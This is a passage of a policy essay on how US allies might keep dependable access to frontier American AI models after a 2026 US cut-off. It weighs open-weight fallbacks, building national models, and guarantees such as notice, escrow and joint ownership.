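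However, the figure covers only "most" models, and any exceptions may be the ones allies want. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, worried that low training requirements would make AI hard to control by monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's wording is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. He guessed 3 × 10^26 for the first Fable 5, and thought newer methods might now reach the same level with about a third of that. Such guesses have been wrong before, and Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute.

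The final training run is also only part of the computing that goes into a model. A laboratory first pays for experiments, many of which fail, and a newcomer has to repeat some of the leaders' experiments because the leaders no longer publish their methods. Small experiments can also mislead a newcomer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a tiny run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A team that can afford only tiny runs would probably discard it.

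Kaplan's data also suggest a cheaper route. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for solving tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so the later training accounts for much of the gain. An ally could skip pretraining, the most expensive stage, by taking someone else's open-weight model and spending its money on reinforcement learning for the jobs it cares about. It would still need good training tasks and people to write them, though these don't require a gigawatt of power.

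### The cheap hedge

An ally that doesn't want to train its own model can download a Chinese one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. By coincidence, ENISA also waited 93 days for Mythos 5. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An ally that lost every American service that day could therefore have continued its general work with a model about as good as the best closed models of early September.

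Cyber work would have suffered more. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British-American assessment that NIST published in July, gives an example of such a gap. The testers asked models to build working attacks on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker likes, while the strongest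 closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. It did better in the assessment's simulated break-in at a company, getting about halfway. The V8 score comes from a single benchmark, so its margin of error is wide.

Models that lag the frontier can still be useful. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Attackers can download it too, so an ally whose defenders had nothing better would face attackers at least as well equipped.

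All these lags compare public models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts also show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, so an open-weight model trails the best existing model by more than 93 days.

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips working together to serve Kimi K3. At the price per chip of a large cluster, one installation would cost $2 to $3 million, and a government would need many. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national system for running open-weight or licensed models at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The worked example of the decision rule assumed a fallback costing $1 billion a year, so step 1 looks like even better value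 than it did in that example.

Chinese open-weight models are becoming a weaker hedge for allies that distrust Washington. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). In the same month, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so the controls should not affect models that allies have already downloaded, but they may affect future ones. An ally that turned to Chinese models would have to worry about Beijing as well as Washington, and it would be weakest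 in cyber defence, where it most needed a substitute.

Washington could also cut off access to open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence of open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the other way. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips to run them, because a download site or cloud service can disappear as easily as a hosted model.

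### Is the frontier out of reach?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability, and that the gap will probably widen. They recommend that dependent states spend their money on running models, testing them and training people. In their account, even Britain is paying for these things rather than for parity with the United States and China.

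European advocates of larger programmes are more hopeful. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026) reports that the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed in late November 2026 that Europe raise its share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. This target is very ambitious, since all countries outside the United States and China have together received only 18% since 2022. The advocates can point to Mistral, to Anthropic's figures and to seven gigafactories that would each be large enough for a 10^26 run. They can also argue that an economy of Europe's size can afford €30 billion, so its difficulty is organisation.

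The two sides are partly answering different questions. The envoy's plan would concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, where a model some months behind the best is often good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski are asking about keeping pace with the leaders, above all in cyber defence. Their case is stronger there, because an ally would need to match unreleased models using methods their developers haven't published. But their cost estimate relies on outside figures for training runs, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of those are too high. A European model six months behind the frontier now looks achievable with a few billion euros and steady management. It is less clear that it would be worth building, since a free Chinese model is three months behind.

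### A bomb and a model

Britain, France and China each took five or six years to build a first nuclear bomb once they were ready to try. Their bombs then deterred attack for decades, although the Soviet Union and the United States had far more. An ally's frontier model, by contrast, starts to lose value as soon as it is trained.

If a frontier training run costs $300 million this year and costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, an ally that wants to stay at the frontier would pay $12.9 billion for a run in three years. An ally content with this year's level could train the same model for about $13 million by then, because the computing needed to reach a fixed standard halves about every eight months. A nuclear programme does not face this choice, because even an old, inexpensive bomb remains a deterrent.

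How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on its use. A translation system that satisfies Ticino this year will satisfy it next year, whatever Anthropic releases. A cyber model competes with attackers who are using something newer, so last year's version may find no vulnerabilities that they haven't already found. Allies felt the effects of lower-tier access most in cyber defence, where a model of their own would also become outdated soonest.

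The missiles that carry nuclear bombs eventually need replacing, as Britain found with Polaris. An ally that trains its models on Nvidia chips would also need the next generation of equipment, but within a few years instead of a few decades.

Allies can also download open-weight AI models three months behind the best American ones and use them while they decide whether to build their own. France had no such option with nuclear weapons and had to choose between American protection and a full programme. An ally that takes this cheap fallback has much less reason to go further, so predictions based on the nuclear histories probably overestimate how many allies will try to build a frontier model.

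Comparisons with Britain's nuclear program may overstate what allies would gain by building their own frontier AI. Congress readmitted Britain to nuclear cooperation in 1958 because it had shown that it could make nuclear weapons alone, and it did not have to prove this again. An ally that matched the best American model in 2026 would have to match a newer one in 2027 to keep its bargaining position.

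## Proposals for making allied access dependable

An ally that decides against training its own frontier model needs assurance that it can keep using someone else's. As of 2026, five proposals might provide that assurance, ranging from a list that diplomats discussed over dinner to a jointly funded AI project. None of them yet requires the US government to warn an ally before cutting off its access.

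### The list discussed at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France on 15 June 2026, three days after the order to Anthropic. At the opening dinner, allied delegates asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a list of "trusted partners" that could keep using the restricted models. The partners might be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The allies argued that better tools would help them defend their networks against China, an appeal that The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described as "pitched in Washington's own language".

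At least one American official told the New York Post that an exemption for another country would be "completely illogical", as Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) reported. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), but did not settle who could use them. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, adds that the leaders agreed to share data and work towards common ways of testing models, and that President Macron expected progress on access within weeks.

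Washington then drew up lists of companies. Lutnick's letter of 26 June readmitted only American institutions. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that offered models before their public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that its rules were unclear to outsiders.

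Neither Washington nor the G7 has published a list of trusted countries. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that such a list would sort Western countries into tiers. Allies that narrowly missed the list would have a stronger reason to hedge than they do now, as Poland would have had under the 2025 diffusion rule.

### American packages and a supply-chain pact

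The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a programme for selling American AI abroad. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department selects some of these packages, which then get priority for federal loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

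That kind of insurance protects American investors from foreign governments, but the order gives foreign buyers no protection from the American government. Every package must comply with American export controls, and the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A country that had bought a package containing Fable 5 would have lost the model in June like everyone else. The programme could still help a buyer who bargains well, because each proposal must state who will build, own and operate the data centres. An ally that owned its data centre could run a different model there after a cut-off.

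Pax Silica is an American-led group that works on the supply chains behind AI, such as chips and critical minerals. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan. The EU joined in late June, as Axios noted, while the American controls still kept it from the strongest models.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories pledged to protect sensitive technologies from theft and hostile acquisition, and infrastructure such as ports and energy networks from disruption. They also proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They endorsed "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but did not promise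 any country access to an AI model.

This seems a missed opportunity, because allies have the most bargaining power in supply chains. American AI needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the declaration, so neither has yet given away that bargaining power there. Bean, who defends Pax Silica, reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and leaves out Canada.

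### A jointly funded frontier project

The most ambitious proposal is for the United States and its allies to build frontier models together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a partnership between governments and companies that would start with one pilot model and absorb other Western frontier projects if it succeeded. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and skilled people. Belfield compares the partnership with private projects and with a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility.

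The partnership could run the model centrally and let members send it questions, or it could transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield compares the second method to enriching uranium at a central plant and shipping the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that the licensed bodies had not copied the weights or trained the model to do dangerous things.

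The partnership would give allies much less power than the word "partnership" implies. Belfield considers voting by consensus, by majority and by financial contribution, and expects the United States to reject all three because it could be outvoted or deadlocked. He thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult its partners, who could complain or leave. The computers would be in the United States, under American security. His main model is the F-35 programme, whose partners got access and technology according to how much they paid, so the partnership would have its own tiers.

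The case for sharing costs has also weakened since 2024. Belfield assumed that training runs would grow to about 10^29 computing operations by 2030 and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He conceded that large improvements in algorithms would make the proposal much less compelling. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a thousandth of that computation to train, though experiments and serving users still cost a great deal.

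### Guarantees of continuity

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate the kind of assurance that governments already seek for energy and defence supplies. The producing state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and provide a remedy if it broke these commitments. They also want AI companies to build systems that let allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams keep access when other users lose it.

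Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. This is their answer to the objection that the June cut-off may never be repeated because it ended within weeks and embarrassed everyone involved. They also note that the United States takes the same precautions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

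### What each feature would give an ally

These proposals combine seven features, and history offers a rough test of each.

| Feature | Who could still cut the ally off | Nearest precedent | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Washington, by rewriting them | The 2025 diffusion rule | The next administration withdrew it |
| Notice before withdrawal | Washington, once the notice ran out | The American defence treaty with Taiwan | Washington observed the year's notice |
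| Hosting on the ally's soil | Whoever controls the weights | American warheads in West Germany | Still under American control |
| Weights in escrow | Nobody, for copies already deposited | Britain's Polaris and Trident missiles | In British hands since the 1960s |
| A share in testing | The White House, by asking the companies | Britain's AI Security Institute | Lost and regained in 2026 |
| A consultation body | Washington | NATO's Nuclear Planning Group | Has met since the 1960s |
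| Joint ownership | The state that hosts the computers | The F-35 partnership | Washington expelled Turkey |

Published criteria would show an ally what it must do to keep its access, and its diplomats could object before a restriction took effect. But a government can write public criteria to suit one country, as Congress did in 1958 when it offered nuclear weapon designs to allies that had made "substantial progress" and only Britain qualified.

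Notice gives an ally time to move its work elsewhere. The United States kept such a promise to Taiwan. Their defence treaty let either side leave on a year's notice, and it stayed in force through 1979 even though President Carter recognised Beijing on 1 January. Congress used that year to pass a law providing for continued arms sales to Taiwan.

Hosting a model in an ally's own country protects the ally's privacy more than its access. The June order bound Anthropic itself, so it covered the models on every cloud platform. Similarly, American warheads on West German soil stayed under the American president's control. Local hosting protects access only if the ally's own staff hold the weights and can run them without a remote key.

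Under escrow, a third party would keep a copy of the weights and give it to the ally if the developer withdrew the service. The third party would have to be outside American jurisdiction, or Washington could forbid the handover. It would also need the copy before any quarrel began. The Soviet Union, for example, had a sample bomb for China packed in railway cars but never sent it. The copy would be useful only for a while after the handover. At their late-2026 lag behind the frontier, free open-weight models would match it within about three months for general work and six or seven months for cyber work, so cyber agencies would gain the most. To keep the escrowed copy current, the developer would have to deposit every new version.

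An ally that takes part in testing gets early warning of what a model can do, but Britain's experience shows how easily an ally can lose that role. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported on 25 September that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute tested them. By 11 October the administration had withdrawn its request that the companies not share models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the request was already in force on 1 September, it would explain why the institute missed Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra before release the same week.

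A consultation body could do little in a crisis like June's, when Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It would be more useful for agreeing on criteria beforehand, as West Germany and Britain did when they drafted NATO's guidelines on battlefield nuclear weapons. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, made a similar case to Axios, saying that partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

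Joint ownership protects an ally only if the ally also shares control. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program even though Turkey was a partner. Belfield describes a technical form of shared control for a separate agreement on chips, in which the chips would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Any member could then block the others' training runs. An ally worried about a cut-off needs a system that no single member can stop. The simplest way to build one is to give each member a full copy of the weights, but then nobody could stop a member from misusing them.

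### A year's notice in numbers

Under the decision rule, advance notice of a cut-off could weaken an ally's case for building its own system. In the original example, a $10bn system that averts a $60bn loss is worth building if the annual chance of a cut-off is above 16.7%. If Washington promised a year's notice, and the ally used that year to retrain staff and move half of the affected work to other models, the avertable loss would fall to $30bn and the threshold would rise to 10/30, or 33.3%.

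The ally also gains from the promise if it was never going to build. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at 10%, the promise lowers its expected loss from $6bn to $3bn a year, so it should be willing to give up at most $3bn a year in money or concessions to get it.

The promise of notice helps an ally less if the ally doubts Washington will keep it. If it thinks Washington would honour the promise in half of all cut-offs, its average avertable loss is $45bn and its threshold for building is 22.2%. Notice also does less to discourage a group of allies from building. If five allies share the $10bn, their threshold is 6.7% with notice and 3.3% without it.

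The June order lasted 18 days. If Anthropic's foreign customers had been entitled to even a month's notice, and Washington and the company had taken no longer to settle their dispute, no one would have lost access.

### After the next election

An access guarantee would be safer as a public treaty or an act of Congress than as a joint statement by two leaders, because a president can quickly drop a predecessor's policy. The diffusion rule lasted four months, and the McMahon Act overrode Roosevelt's private promise of post-war atomic cooperation with Britain.

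Close working relationships also help make access dependable. Either party can end the UKUSA intelligence agreement at will, yet it has lasted eighty years because the partners are useful to each other and their staff are in daily contact. The 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain has both the legal force of a treaty and this kind of working relationship. NATO's access to OpenAI and Anthropic models could become dependable in the same way if NATO staff became useful to the companies, for instance by reporting weaknesses they find in the models.

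### The case against binding promises

Washington has some good reasons not to bind itself.

One objection is that models could leak to rivals. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had good enough security to stop criminal gangs from stealing its weights, let alone states. Each additional country that holds a copy gives thieves another target. Spies can also come from allied countries, as the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, did. Belfield replies that several of the other atomic spies were American, and that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. The risk of theft is a serious argument against escrow and against sending weights to many countries, but it hardly applies to notice, published criteria or consultation, since none of these gives anyone a copy of the model.

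A binding promise would also deprive Washington of leverage of the kind it used on Ukraine in March 2025. According to Axios, the Trump administration now judges allies by how much they help the United States win the AI race, and a government with that outlook will want to keep access as a reward. But threats push allies towards substitutes, and even with a binding promise Washington would keep its control over chips, troops and aircraft parts. I suspect Washington offers no guarantee more because of leverage than because of security.

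The hardest objection is that developers sometimes discover a danger only after releasing a model. A strict promise of a year's notice would force Washington to leave a dangerous model available abroad for that year, and Washington could never recall weights that an ally already held. Any workable guarantee would therefore need an emergency clause. But Washington could invoke the clause so freely that the promise would mean little, since Lutnick cited national security in June without needing agreement from anyone outside his department.

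A time limit on suspensions would help. Suppose Washington could suspend access immediately for up to 30 days, but then had to restore it and give a year's notice before ending it permanently. If losses accrued evenly over time, the suspension would cost the ally about $5bn, raising its avertable loss from $30bn to $35bn. The threshold for building would fall only from 33.3% to 28.6%, and Washington would have a month to investigate.

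The guarantee could also require equal treatment, so that a vetted ally would lose access only when a vetted American organisation did. Lutnick evidently accepted that careful users could have Mythos 5 safely when he readmitted selected American institutions first. A German or British cyber agency that passed the same checks would have been no more dangerous. In return, allies would have to accept American inspections of their security. Equal treatment would matter most to allied cyber agencies, since a major attack could come during the 30 days.
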